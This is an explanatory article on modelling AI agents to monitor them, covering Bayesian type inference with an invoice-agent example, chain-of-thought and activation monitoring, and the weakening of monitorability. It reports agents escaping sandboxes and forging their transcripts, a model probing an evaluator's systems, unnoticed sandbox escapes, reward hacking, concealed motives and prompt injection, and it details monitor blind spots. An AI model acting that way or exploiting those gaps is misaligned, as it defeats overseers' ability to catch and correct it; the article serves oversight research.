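# Modelling AI agents in order to monitor them: inferring types, policies and goals, and the limits of doing so

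## What a monitor needs to know about an agent

Agent modelling is the study of how one agent observes another and infers what kind of agent it is, what it will do next and what it is trying to achieve. The methods come from game theory, chess and poker programs, and software that infers people's plans. They are now also used to monitor AI agents. Companies let these agents, mostly language models equipped with tools, write code, send messages and spend money with little supervision, often while a second AI system watches. This second system is a *monitor*, and it judges whether to let the agent continue, look closer or call a person. The agent it watches is the *monitored agent*, or "modelled agent" in the older literature. The monitor works from a *trace*, a record of one run of the agent that includes its inputs, actions, tool results, messages and any recorded reasoning.

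### What an agent model predicts

*Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, a survey of the field by Albrecht and Stone (2018), defines an *agent model* as a function from an observed history to a prediction about an agent. The definition is loose because it doesn't require the model to resemble the agent's inner workings. A tally of how often an agent has taken each action is an agent model, and so is a language model that reads a trace and answers a question about it.

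A monitor's simplest prediction is the agent's next action. P(*a* | *H*) is the probability that the agent takes action *a* after history *H*, and the agent's *policy* is the rule that gives this probability for every action after every history. A monitor can also try to predict the agent's *type*, which is one of a list of policies that the monitor thinks the agent might have. This list is the *type space*. A *goal* is an outcome, or a measure of outcomes, that the agent's actions serve. A *belief* is something the agent takes to be true about its situation, for instance that the database it is about to wipe is only a test copy.

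Agents with different goals or beliefs can take the same actions. Suppose two agents book flights for a company, one aiming to keep travel costs down and the other to send as much business as possible to one airline. As long as that airline sells the cheapest seats, both agents book the same flights, and a monitor that models only the next action will predict both perfectly but cannot tell them apart. When the airline raises its fares and is no longer the cheapest, the second agent keeps booking it. A third agent that aims to keep costs down might book the same overpriced seat because it is reading last month's fares and wrongly believes the seat is still the cheapest.

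Real agents raise the same difficulty. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes a monitor for the company's coding agent, gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action such as deleting a shared branch of code:

- It may understand what the user wants and go further than the user would approve.
- It may think the branch is its own.
- Someone may have planted instructions in a file or web page that it read, an attack known as *prompt injection*.
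- It may be pursuing a goal of its own.

The command is the same in each case.

Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, splits the problem into two steps. An observer first learns a process that produces a model for a given agent or class of agents. That model then turns an observed scene into "insights", such as the agent's intention or its most likely next decision. Cuzzolin argues that no single kind of insight is the preferred output, because the useful one depends on the situation. He also points out that nobody can observe another agent's mental states directly. A monitor can therefore check a predicted action against the trace a moment later, but it can only infer the agent's goal from the actions recorded there.

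### From fictitious play to AI monitors

One of the oldest methods is *fictitious play*, which George Brown introduced in 1951 as a way to compute solutions to games. Each player counts how often the other has made each move and treats those frequencies as the other's strategy, so an opponent that has played rock in 60 of 100 rounds is expected to play it next with probability 0.6. In 1967 John Harsanyi analysed games in which players hold beliefs about one another's types. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that players who update such beliefs by Bayes' rule eventually predict each other's future play as closely as one likes, provided their beliefs give some probability, however small, to every course of play that can really happen. Plan recognition developed separately, in AI and computational linguistics. Its early methods date from the late 1970s, and in the 1980s researchers built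 them into dialogue systems to infer what users wanted. For example, someone who asks a station's computer when a train leaves probably wants to catch it, so the computer can tell them the platform as well.

Chess programs mostly assumed a flawless opponent. From the 1980s on, some researchers noticed that a program could do better by modelling a real player's weaknesses, such as a limited depth of search. This work gave the field its other name, "opponent modelling". Poker added hidden cards, and simulated robot soccer added unreliable sensors. The researchers working on these domains had little to do with one another. Albrecht and Stone found that the earlier surveys each covered one domain and cited few of the same works. Their own survey covered seven families of methods, and its examples of applications included tutoring software, military systems and self-driving cars. Eight years later,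 monitoring AI agents is a large new application. According to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), it is now common to have a language model review an agent's actions, its reasoning text or both, in order to block actions before they cause harm. *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, names AI companies, third-party organisations and governments as users of such monitors. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) calls AI monitors the main oversight of the agents that developers run internally.

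### What the methods assume

Every method of agent modelling assumes something about the agent and about how much of it the observer can see. Albrecht and Stone list these assumptions as a series of questions, and for a deployed language-model agent the answers usually make modelling harder.

A monitor needs to know whether the agent chooses at random. An agent is deterministic if, after every history, one action has probability 1. Such an agent is much easier to learn, because simple structures like decision trees can represent it and a single wrong prediction proves the monitor's model of it wrong. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and the software around it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, so the same history can lead to different actions on two runs. A single odd action is then only weak evidence, and the monitor has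 to reason in probabilities.

Early methods also assumed that the agent's behaviour was fixed. In the simplest case, the agent reacts only to its latest observation. A language model's weights normally stay the same during a run, but the agent's next action depends on everything it has read so far, and a single planted instruction can change its behaviour halfway through. Between runs, the developer may replace the model with a newer version. A policy is by definition a rule over whole histories, so an agent that reacts to what it reads has not changed its policy. But the monitor will hardly ever see the same long history twice, so it has to work with a shortened version, and relative to that version the agent's behaviour does change.

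Shortening the history raises the question of which parts of it the agent's choice depends on. These parts are called *decision factors*. Many methods assume that the modeller knows them or can reconstruct them from the history, and predictions can be very unreliable when the modeller can do neither. A board game has few possible factors. A language-model agent's choice could depend on the size of a payment, a comment in a source file or the wording of a request from an hour ago, and the people who built the agent may not know which.

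A monitor of several agents also needs to know whether they choose independently. Two agents are independent if the probability of their joint action is the product of the separate probabilities, P(*a*₁, *a*₂ | *H*) = P(*a*₁ | *H*) × P(*a*₂ | *H*). Independent agents may still react to what the others did earlier, since that is part of *H*. Language-model agents often don't meet even this weak condition, because many are copies of one model and can share its faults, and one agent may hand parts of its task to others. A monitor that looks only at the agent doing the delegated part sees an instruction that appears to come from the user, so everything looks authorised. Anthropic therefore checks the task when one agent hands it over and the work when it comes back. The monitor may also be correlated with the agent it watches, since developers often build monitors from their own internal models,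 as monika_j and Hobbhahn note, and a monitor that shares the agent's training could share its blind spots.

How much an observer can see depends on the setting. A chess player sees the whole board and every move, a poker player can't see the other player's cards, and a robot soccer player may have to infer even the actions, such as a pass from a change in the ball's speed and direction. Language-model agents are easier to observe than robots in one respect, because the software can log every tool call exactly. But the monitor often sees less than the agent does. The classifier in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tools' results or the agent's own prose. If the agent cancels a job whose number the user never mentioned, this monitor cannot tell whether the agent looked the number up or made it up.

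Albrecht and Stone also ask whether the agents have common or conflicting goals. The answer affects how to interpret an action. An agent that switches off a log may be saving disk space if it shares its operator's goals, or hiding something if it does not. A chess program can be designed to assume that its opponent wants to win, because the rules set that goal, but a monitor has to work out whether the agent shares its operator's goals.

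Most plan recognition also assumed that the agent does not know anyone is watching, a setting usually called "keyhole" plan recognition. This assumption fits a person going about daily business in view of a sensor, but it fails for many deployed agents, which can know they are being observed. For example, when Claude Code's classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the refusal and the reason for it.

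### What the monitor decides

A poker program models its opponent in order to win, and a robot that joins an unfamiliar team models its teammates in order to cooperate. Both use the model to choose their own actions. They either predict what the other agent will do and pick the best reply, or give it a label such as "aggressive" and pick a strategy prepared in advance for that type. A monitor instead uses its model to decide whether to allow an action, look closer, stop the agent or call a person. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) uses *monitorability* to mean how well one can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended. It describes monitoring as a way to prevent harm by triggering automatic safeguards or human review.

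Claude Code's auto mode includes all four decisions. Actions that cannot do much damage, such as reading a file or editing one inside the project, go ahead without a check. A fast filter checks everything else, answering only yes or no and leaning towards blocking. If it flags an action, the same model reasons about that action in a second pass before deciding. If it still decides to block, the system gives the agent the reason, and the agent can look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, the system stops the agent and calls the user, or ends the process if no user is present. OpenAI uses a longer chain for the agents it runs internally. The chain in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) starts with *activation probes*, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity and output a score for some property. It continues with a model-based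 reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally a human response.

People used to make the first of these decisions themselves, and many were careless. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission requests. In an experiment for the company, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among routine ones, and only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more requests. The testers had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, so engineers on a live system may well be more careful. But that explains the decline over a session less easily, so the decline is the better reason to have a machine do the routine checks.

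Errors also have different consequences in monitoring. A poker program with a slightly wrong model loses a little on each hand and can correct itself over the next thousand hands. A monitor sees mostly harmless runs, and nearly all the damage comes from the few harmful ones. A model that predicts ordinary runs very well but the rare harmful run badly would be good by the standards of the older work, but close to useless for monitoring.

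A monitor needs at least a rough idea of why an agent attempted a dangerous action to choose between a retry, a full stop and a call to a person. It may not need to know the agent's goals or beliefs just to block the action. Anthropic takes the view that blocking is the right defence for all four causes of a dangerous action, and for a single action this seems right. After the block, an agent that made an honest mistake needs a correction and can carry on. An agent that has read planted instructions should not carry on while those instructions are still in its context. If the agent has a goal of its own, every other run of the same model comes under suspicion. The monitor also needs a rough idea of the cause when harm comes from a series of steps, none of which would justify a block by itself.

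### The invoice agent

A small example with invented numbers illustrates the definitions. A company has an agent that handles suppliers' invoices. The agent either checks each invoice against the original order, pays it unchecked, or refers it to a person. The monitor considers three types of agent. A careful agent checks most invoices. A hasty agent often skips the check. A biased agent acts exactly like a careful one except with supplier X, whose invoices it mostly pays unchecked. Before seeing the agent handle any invoices, the monitor assigns each type a probability, called a *prior*.

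| Type | Prior | Invoices from | Check the order | Pay unchecked | Refer to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.90 | any supplier | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Hasty | 0.08 | any supplier | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Biased | 0.02 | supplier X | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| | | all other suppliers | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

Almost every assumption in the example makes the monitor's task easier. The agent chooses at random, but its behaviour doesn't change over time, the supplier's name is the only factor that matters, there is just one agent, and the monitor sees every action.

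The monitor can already use the table to predict the next action. For an invoice from an ordinary supplier, the probability of an unchecked payment is the average over the types, weighted by their priors: 0.90 × 0.05 + 0.08 × 0.40 + 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.078. For an invoice from supplier X, the last term becomes 0.02 × 0.65 and the total is 0.090. The biased type barely changes the forecast, though it may be the type the company would most like to know about. The monitor also can't tell a biased agent from a careful one by watching ordinary invoices, because both have the same policy on those, like the two flight bookers while the favoured airline was cheap.

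An agent's type also doesn't determine its reasons. Three biased agents could have the same row in the table for different reasons. One might have the goal of enriching supplier X. Another might believe, wrongly, that another department has already checked X's invoices. The third might be following a line of hidden text in X's invoices instructing any AI system to pay at once.

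## Choosing the evidence the monitor sees

The three biased agents at the end of the invoice example pay supplier X unchecked for different reasons. The monitor can't distinguish them using only a log of payments, but other evidence might help. One agent wrongly thinks another department has checked the invoices, and it may mention this if it writes out its reasoning before it pays. The text of the invoices would show the hidden line that another agent obeys. But each kind of evidence takes resources to collect and can mislead the monitor.

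### Actions and their effects

Actions are the easiest evidence to collect and among the hardest for an agent to misrepresent. The company that deploys the agent usually already logs them as tool calls. A monitor can estimate the agent's policy and predict its next action from counts of past actions alone. Over many runs, it can also use these counts to tell types apart, as long as the runs include cases where the types behave differently.

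Effects are the changes an action leaves in the world, such as a payment in a bank's records or a connection in a network log. Other systems record them, so they can expose behaviour that a reader of the trace would miss. UK AISI describes a model that was given a hacking exercise made impossible by a mistake in the set-up. The model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's evaluation systems, and the attempt set off a security alert. However, evidence from effects arrives late. In this case, the alert came only once the attempt was under way.

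Independent records matter because an agent may be able to edit its own trace. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running on a cybersecurity benchmark broke out of their *sandboxes*, the closed environments meant to contain them, and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, investigated. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that METR found the agents had researched how to forge or delete their own transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained successful forgeries. These were all small, but METR could not rule out that it had missed better ones.

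Even an accurate log of actions can look harmless. UK AISI had models try to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor read only their actions. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped the weakest sandbox without triggering an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with fewer than 15% for earlier models. The model, a pre-release version with its safeguards off, refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly every escape that needed the most complex actions, which suggests that actions alone are good evidence of long, complicated misbehaviour but poor evidence of anything that takes one or two steps.

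### Messages and reports

Agents also write messages to people and other agents to report progress, ask questions and hand over tasks. These messages can reveal an agent's beliefs directly. For example, an agent that reports having deleted "the test copy" shows which database it thinks it deleted. Messages are very easy to collect, and both the user and the deploying company have them. A monitor can also compare them with the log. If the agent reports that all the tests passed but the log shows that it never ran them, something is wrong, whatever the agent's reasons.

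An agent writes its messages for a reader, so they can leave out information that would help a monitor. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) tested this by asking models a follow-up question after they had answered a problem, for example whether they had meaningfully used a hint to choose their answer. Monitors improved more when they saw the model's reasoning about the follow-up question than when they saw only its reply. The models were less forthcoming in their replies to the user than in their reasoning.

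A monitor can also drop a correct suspicion after reading an agent's plausible explanation. This is a good reason to have the monitor judge the agent's actions before it reads the explanation, or to leave the explanation out altogether, as Claude Code's classifier does.

### Recorded reasoning

A reasoning model writes out its working in ordinary language, its *chain of thought*, before it answers or acts. An agent may state its aims and beliefs there, so this text is the most direct evidence of goals that a monitor can read. OpenAI's explanation is that training rewards only the final result, not the reasoning, so the model keeps whatever text helps it reach that result and has no incentive to make the text look good. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a joint paper by researchers from most of the leading AI companies and several safety organisations, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025)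 called the opportunity to monitor this reasoning promising but fragile.

METR measured how much it helps a monitor to see an agent's reasoning as well as its actions. It gave each agent an ordinary software task and a secret side task, and showed the monitor the transcript and the ordinary task but not the side task. It set each monitor's alarm threshold so that 5% of innocent runs would trigger it. With OpenAI's GPT-5 as the agent, monitors caught an average of 52% of the successful side tasks without seeing the reasoning and 80% when they could see it. When the strongest monitor failed, the agent had often done most of the side task in its reasoning, so the only visible action was writing a short answer to a file.

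The gain was smaller for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR had only summaries of that model's reasoning, but monitors also caught it very often without them, which left less room for improvement. The experiment used only six main tasks and nine side tasks, and METR had not pushed the agents to conceal anything in their reasoning. An agent that tried to conceal its reasoning would probably lower the 80% figure.

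OpenAI's suite is broader, with 13 evaluations in 24 environments. Some make a controlled change, such as planting a hint, and test whether the monitor can tell from the reasoning that the change affected the agent's behaviour. Others use problems with only a few possible solutions, and the monitor has to identify which one the agent used. In the rest, the monitor has to predict a measurable property of the result, such as whether the agent cheated on a coding task. The basic score, called g-mean², is the detection rate multiplied by the share of harmless runs that the monitor lets through, so a monitor that flags every run scores zero. METR's averages would give 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76 with reasoning and 0.52 × 0.95 = 0.49 without.

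OpenAI found that in almost every setting, reading a model's reasoning was substantially more effective than reading only its actions and final answers. Longer reasoning was also easier to monitor. A company can therefore replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons at length, and get similar ability that is easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the extra computation this takes a "monitorability tax". Monitorability was very low, however, in a test of whether models reason openly about pleasing the user.

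These scores are noisy. To find out whether a planted change affects the agent, researchers run the same problem 30 times with the change and 30 times without it, and take the difference between the two rates of the target behaviour. Some changes that do nothing will seem to have an effect by luck, and the monitor loses marks for missing a cause that was never there. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, traced an apparent drop in monitorability during one OpenAI training run to this error. The drop appeared on a test meant to catch deliberate underperformance, which the model had mostly stopped doing. The researchers now use 60% of the runs to select problems and the rest to score the monitor, so that a lucky result in the first set doesn't affect the score.

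Reasoning is also harder to monitor in practice, because another language model has to read it and it can run to tens of thousands of words. Access is a bigger obstacle, since the developer holds the full text and outsiders often get a summary or nothing. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, the documentation for a service that checks customers' agents, describes a monitor that reads both reasoning and actions. The customer receives at most a category of concern, without the transcript behind it. The monitor runs alongside the agent, so a harmful action may be complete before the alert arrives. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) found that reasoning helped when an agent revealed its side task only there. Its main experiments still used only actions, because reasoning may be unavailable or unfaithful.

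### Why the reasoning need not match the action

A language model produces its reasoning and its action by the same process, one piece of text at a time, with a great deal of internal computation before each piece. The written reasoning influences the action because the model reads it back, but the model need not write down everything else that influences the action. Suppose the invoice agent favours supplier X because of something it picked up in training. Before paying, it might write that the amount matches earlier invoices, which can be true without being the reason it pays.

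Guan and colleagues distinguish reasoning that omits the relevant information from reasoning that includes it in a form the monitor can't understand. *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, a talk by an OpenAI researcher, notes that models already use some words in idiosyncratic ways, though it is unclear how much this hampers monitors. Many omissions are harmless. If an agent skips the step 2 × 2 = 4 in a long multiplication, a monitor that knows the answer will still follow. Omitting a motive is worse, especially if the actions also look innocent. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue.

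*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) points out that even full, legible reasoning is no use unless the monitor acts on it. METR's monitors often described an odd action accurately but didn't rate it suspicious enough to flag.

An agent's written reasoning is most trustworthy when the agent can't do the task without it. If sabotage takes long planning, and the model can only plan at length in writing, the plan has to appear somewhere in the text. This argument weakens as models learn to do more without writing.

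### Internal activations

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every piece of text. These numbers are its *activations*, and an activation probe turns them into a score. To train one, researchers collect examples that have the property of interest and examples that lack it, run the model on both, and record the activations at a chosen layer. In the simplest method, *difference-in-means*, they average each group and subtract:

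*w* = (mean activation with the property) − (mean activation without it)

The result *w* is a direction in the space of activations. To score a new activation *h*, we compute *w* · *h* by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the products. Suppose each activation had only two numbers, with an average of (3, 1) on cheating examples and (1, 1) on honest ones. Subtracting the honest average from the cheating average gives *w* = (2, 0), so a new activation of (2.5, 4) scores 2 × 2.5 + 0 × 4 = 5. The point halfway between the two averages, (2, 1), scores 4, so an alarm with its threshold at 4 would go off. Real activations have thousands of numbers, but computing the score still takes far less arithmetic than running the model.

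Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) applies this method to *reward hacking*, in which an agent gets rewarded without doing the task as intended. Goodfire, an interpretability company, studied three of the most capable open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three agent benchmarks. It found reward hacking in 50–96% of runs, depending on the model and benchmark. For example, the agents reasoned about hidden tests or copied solutions from memory after the researchers had told them to solve the problem themselves.

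The researchers then computed a difference-in-means direction from simple synthetic examples of code. To learn what it represented, they searched for the internet text that activated it most strongly. One passage was about manufacturers who design computers to do well on speed tests rather than in real use. Another described a program that was supposed to turn aerial photographs into street maps and back, but cheated by hiding information in an almost imperceptible signal. Goodfire reports that its probes detected reward hacking well beyond their training data and caught cases that chain-of-thought monitors had missed.

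Much of the appeal of probes is their speed. Goodfire mentions an Anthropic investigation that covered 481 million transcripts, and argues that having a second language model judge everything at that scale is slow and prohibitively expensive. A probe can score a run in progress, so the developer can pause it if necessary. Developers can also use high scores to find broken tests that invite cheating, and fix them before further training.

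Both internet passages describe somebody else's cheating, so the signal responds to reading about cheating as well as doing it. An agent asked to audit code for reward hacking might therefore trigger a false alarm. The signal also doesn't prove that the model "knows" it is cheating in the sense of using that knowledge to choose its actions. And reward hacking is much easier to find in a benchmark where at least half the runs contain it than in a deployment where one run in ten thousand does.

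Fewer people have access to a model's activations than to its reasoning. A probe needs the model's internals, so outsiders can build one for an open model but not for a model they reach only through a company's servers. Even the developer may not examine activations. Henry found no mention of activations or interpretability in either METR's or OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face incident. Henry also quotes Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which wrote in December 2025 that most existing techniques struggled with large models and long agentic tasks. Goodfire's results suggest that the techniques are improving, at least for one well-defined kind of misbehaviour.

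### Instructions, permissions and other background facts

The same action can be theft in one company and routine in another. To tell which, the monitor needs to know what the user asked for, what the agent has permission to do and how the organisation works. OpenAI's service for customers, for example, checks whether an agent is interpreting its user's instructions properly. In METR's experiment, the monitor was GPT-4o, an older model. It noticed an agent running a program that searches for security holes, but let the run pass because the program might have been part of the main task. A list of the tools the task required would have shown whether it was.

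The deploying company usually has these facts, or could write them down, while the model's developer often doesn't have them. The main difficulty is keeping them current. A monitor with last month's list of suppliers will flag legitimate payments to new ones. Permissions are a poor substitute for intentions, since an agent with permission to delete any branch of code can still delete the wrong one. The evidence must also show where each instruction came from, or the monitor may treat a line planted in an invoice as an order from the company.

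### What could make agents harder to monitor

UK AISI warns in its December 2026 primer that many monitoring techniques are new, that their limits are poorly understood, and that some of the most useful could degrade as AI develops. In the institute's pre-release tests, Taylor and colleagues found that many of the properties that make models monitorable are already weakening, some faster than they had expected.

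One such property is a model's need to write its reasoning down. UK AISI tested this by having models solve mathematics problems without written working. As 凤凰网 reports, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the best earlier model. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they still struggle to do this over tens of thousands of words. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* had presented the lack of such control as reassuring.

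Part of the change comes from ordinary progress. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) studied OpenAI's own training methods and found that models that predict text better in their first stage of training can also do more reasoning without writing it down. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over what it writes. The team regards both measures as imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, but expects reasoning to become harder to monitor as models grow. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence linking better text prediction to more unwritten reasoning. Developers are unlikely to give up better text prediction for the sake of monitoring, because it is a central aim of the first stage of training.

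A monitor could lose much of the agents' reasoning and the messages between them if model designs change. Some designs let a model feed its internal states back into itself many times before it writes anything, and agents could in principle exchange such states instead of text. Redwood Research proposes that companies report how many steps of computation their models can perform in sequence without producing readable text, and that outside evaluators check the reports. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on interviews with 25 experts, who disagreed about whether such designs will become dominant.

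Training can also make a model's reasoning easier to monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards reasoning for carrying information about the model's output. This stage uses no monitor, so it doesn't risk teaching the model to satisfy a monitor instead of behaving well. The method improved monitorability in three models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately degraded. In models with undamaged reasoning, it helped both chain-of-thought monitors and probes predict unsafe responses. However, a model that learns to write more informative reasoning may still be able to work without writing it down, so the method may not help with an agent that has something to hide.

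UK AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly when misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning. The best evidence to collect depends on what the monitor has to predict:

| Evidence | Question it answers best | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Next action | Past choices in similar situations give the probabilities directly |
| Effects | Type | Outside records show what the agent has really done over many runs |
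| Messages and reports | Next action | Agents often announce what they are about to do |
| Recorded reasoning | Goal | The agent may state its aim and the beliefs behind it |
| Internal activations | Type | A probe can sort runs into kinds that it has learned from examples, such as reward hacking |
| Instructions, permissions and other background facts | Goal | They show which actions serve the task and which need another explanation |

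## Sorting an agent into a known type

A monitor can start with a list of types that the agent might have. It then compares each action with what every type would have done, and shifts its belief towards the types that predicted the action best. In their survey, Albrecht and Stone call this *type-based reasoning*. Its main advantage is speed, because a monitor may need only a few observations to pick a policy from a short list but many to learn one from nothing.

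### Updating beliefs about the type

The procedure has five steps:

1. Write down the types. Each must give a probability for every action the agent could take after any history.
2. Give each type a prior.
3. When the agent acts, multiply each type's probability by the probability that this type gave to the action. This second number is the *likelihood* of the action under the type.
4. Divide the results by their sum so that they add up to 1 again, which is called *normalising*. The new probabilities are the *posterior*, and they serve as the priors for the next action.
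5. Predict or decide with all the types at once, weighting each by its posterior.

The whole calculation fits in one line, in which ∝ means "is proportional to":

P(type | history) ∝ P(history | type) × P(type)

P(history | type) is the product of the likelihoods of all the agent's actions so far under that type. The arrival of an invoice doesn't affect the result if a supplier is equally likely to send it whatever the agent's type, because it multiplies every type's probability by the same number, which normalising removes.

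In the invoice example, the monitor starts at 90% careful, 8% hasty and 2% biased. Suppose four invoices arrive from ordinary suppliers. The agent checks the first, pays the second unchecked, checks the third and pays the fourth unchecked. A careful agent does this with probability 0.80 × 0.05 × 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.0016, and so does a biased one. For a hasty agent, the probability is 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.04. Multiplying by the priors gives 0.00144 for careful, 0.0032 for hasty and 0.000032 for biased, and dividing each by their sum gives the last row of this table:

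| After the agent has | Careful | Hasty | Biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| done nothing yet | 90% | 8% | 2% |
| checked an invoice | 93% | 5% | 2% |
| paid one unchecked | 68% | 30% | 2% |
| checked another | 77% | 21% | 2% |
| paid another unchecked | 31% | 68% | 1% |

An unchecked payment is stronger evidence than a check. It is eight times as likely from a hasty agent as from a careful one (0.40 against 0.05), while a check is only 1.6 times as likely from a careful agent as from a hasty one. It therefore takes more than four checks to offset one unchecked payment. The monitor now estimates a probability of 0.29 that the agent will pay the next ordinary invoice unchecked, up from 0.078 at the start.

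Ordinary invoices still can't separate careful from biased, because any action on one multiplies both probabilities by the same number. Careful was 45 times as probable as biased at the start, and that ratio will be the same after a thousand ordinary invoices. Only an invoice from supplier X can change it.

Suppose the monitor starts again from the priors and the agent pays three invoices from supplier X unchecked. The likelihoods are 0.05³ for a careful agent, 0.40³ for a hasty one and 0.65³ for a biased one, which gives posteriors of about 1%, 48% and 51%. The monitor has nearly ruled out a careful agent but can't tell whether the agent skips checks for everyone or only for X. If the agent then checks an ordinary invoice, the posteriors move to about 1%, 36% and 62%. The agent acted properly, but the probability of bias rose because a hasty agent is less likely than a biased one to check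 an ordinary invoice.

Step 5 matters most when two types are this close in probability. A monitor that acted only on the most probable type would treat the agent as biased, at 51%, and ignore the 48% chance that it is hasty. In both cases someone needs to look at the agent's payments to X, so the monitor can call a person without first settling which type the agent is.

Multiplying likelihoods can also make a monitor far too confident. The invoice table treats each invoice as a separate choice, so if the agent decides once to skip the checks on a batch of ten, the monitor counts that decision as ten pieces of evidence. A more detailed type could allow for this, since a type may depend on the whole history, but the person who writes the table has to think of it.

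### Where the types come from

People who know the task can write the types by hand, as in the invoice example. They can also turn past incidents into types, so an agent that once paid a fraudulent supplier becomes a row in the table. If the company has many old traces, software can group similar ones and estimate a policy for each group. A person still has to judge which groups are harmful, and misbehaviour that has never happened won't form a group.

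A language model can suggest types that nobody has recorded. In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025) showed a language model an agent's recent actions and had it write many short Python programs that might have produced them. Each program predicts one action at each step. To allow for mistakes, the method gives that action a probability of 1 − ε, where ε is small, and divides ε among the other actions. It then weights the programs by Bayes' rule and combines the most probable ones to predict what the agent will do next. Shorter programs get higher priors, on the principle that a simple explanation is more likely to hold in new situations. This prior is questionable for a monitor, because the length of a program is a poor guide to how common that kind of agent is. A program for the biased agent needs an extra line for supplier X, so it would get a lower prior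 than the program for the careful agent, even if biased agents were just as common.

It is safer to have the language model propose the types and ordinary code do the arithmetic. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) tested whether language models can do Bayesian inference themselves. Without written reasoning, the stronger models often ranked the hypotheses correctly but gave them the wrong probabilities. A ranking alone isn't much use to a monitor, which has to treat a 2% chance of bias differently from a 40% chance. With reasoning, the models solved the simple problems exactly. On a hard problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro oversimplified the numbers when it could only reason, but came close to the ideal answer when it could also run code. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) describes a system that divides the work this way. A language model proposes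 an agent's possible preferences and judges how likely each action would be under each of them, and a formula then computes the posterior.

### How many types to keep

A longer list covers more behaviours, but near-duplicates split the probability between them. Suppose the company's list had three almost identical hasty types instead of one. After the four ordinary invoices, they would share the 68% and have about 23% each, so careful, at 31%, would look like the most probable type. The monitor can avoid this by adding up the probabilities of types that call for the same response. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (2015) recommends small sets of types that cover a wide range of behaviour. It generated some of the types for its experiments by simulated evolution and rewarded each candidate for being unlike the others, because otherwise the candidates tended to become nearly identical.

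Another way to cover more behaviour is to give a type adjustable parameters. A hasty agent, for example, might skip the check on anything from 20% to 60% of invoices. Listing every combination of settings as a separate type would take 1,000 types for just three parameters with ten settings each. In *Reasoning about Hypothetical Agent Behaviours and their Parameters*, Albrecht and Stone (2017) instead keep one copy of each type and re-estimate its parameters as they observe the agent's actions. They tested the method in a simulated world where agents have to work together to collect items. Each of the other agents had one of four types, with parameters for skill, range of sight and angle of sight.

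The parameters mattered a great deal. In the smaller of two worlds, an agent that knew the correct parameters for its partner's true type completed 98% of 500 tasks, compared with 71% for an agent that used random parameters. By the end of a task, the first agent gave the true type an average probability of 0.975, while the second gave it only 0.314, hardly better than guessing among four types. The best estimation method raised that figure to 0.574. Yet all the methods ended with an average probability above 0.9 on some type, so they were often confident in the wrong type. A monitor with the right types but badly set parameters could make the same mistake, and its high posterior would not reveal the error.

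Zeros in the table are also a problem. If the careful row gave unchecked payments a probability of 0, one such payment would permanently rule out the careful type, even if the agent had misclicked. Albrecht and Stone therefore add 0.01 to the probability of every action before normalising. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026), which treats language models as Bayesian learners, likewise requires that the model's predictions never rule out an event that can happen.

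### What the priors change

Priors can come from audits: if auditors found that 8% of past agents were hasty, 8% is a sensible starting point. A company that has never caught a biased agent has to guess. Suppose it set the prior for biased at 0.2% instead of 2%, with the difference going to careful. After three unchecked payments to X, the posterior for biased would be about 9%, not 51%. More evidence can make up for an inaccurate prior if it separates the types. Each ordinary invoice that the agent checks favours biased over hasty by a factor of 1.6, so about five of them cancel a tenfold error in the prior.

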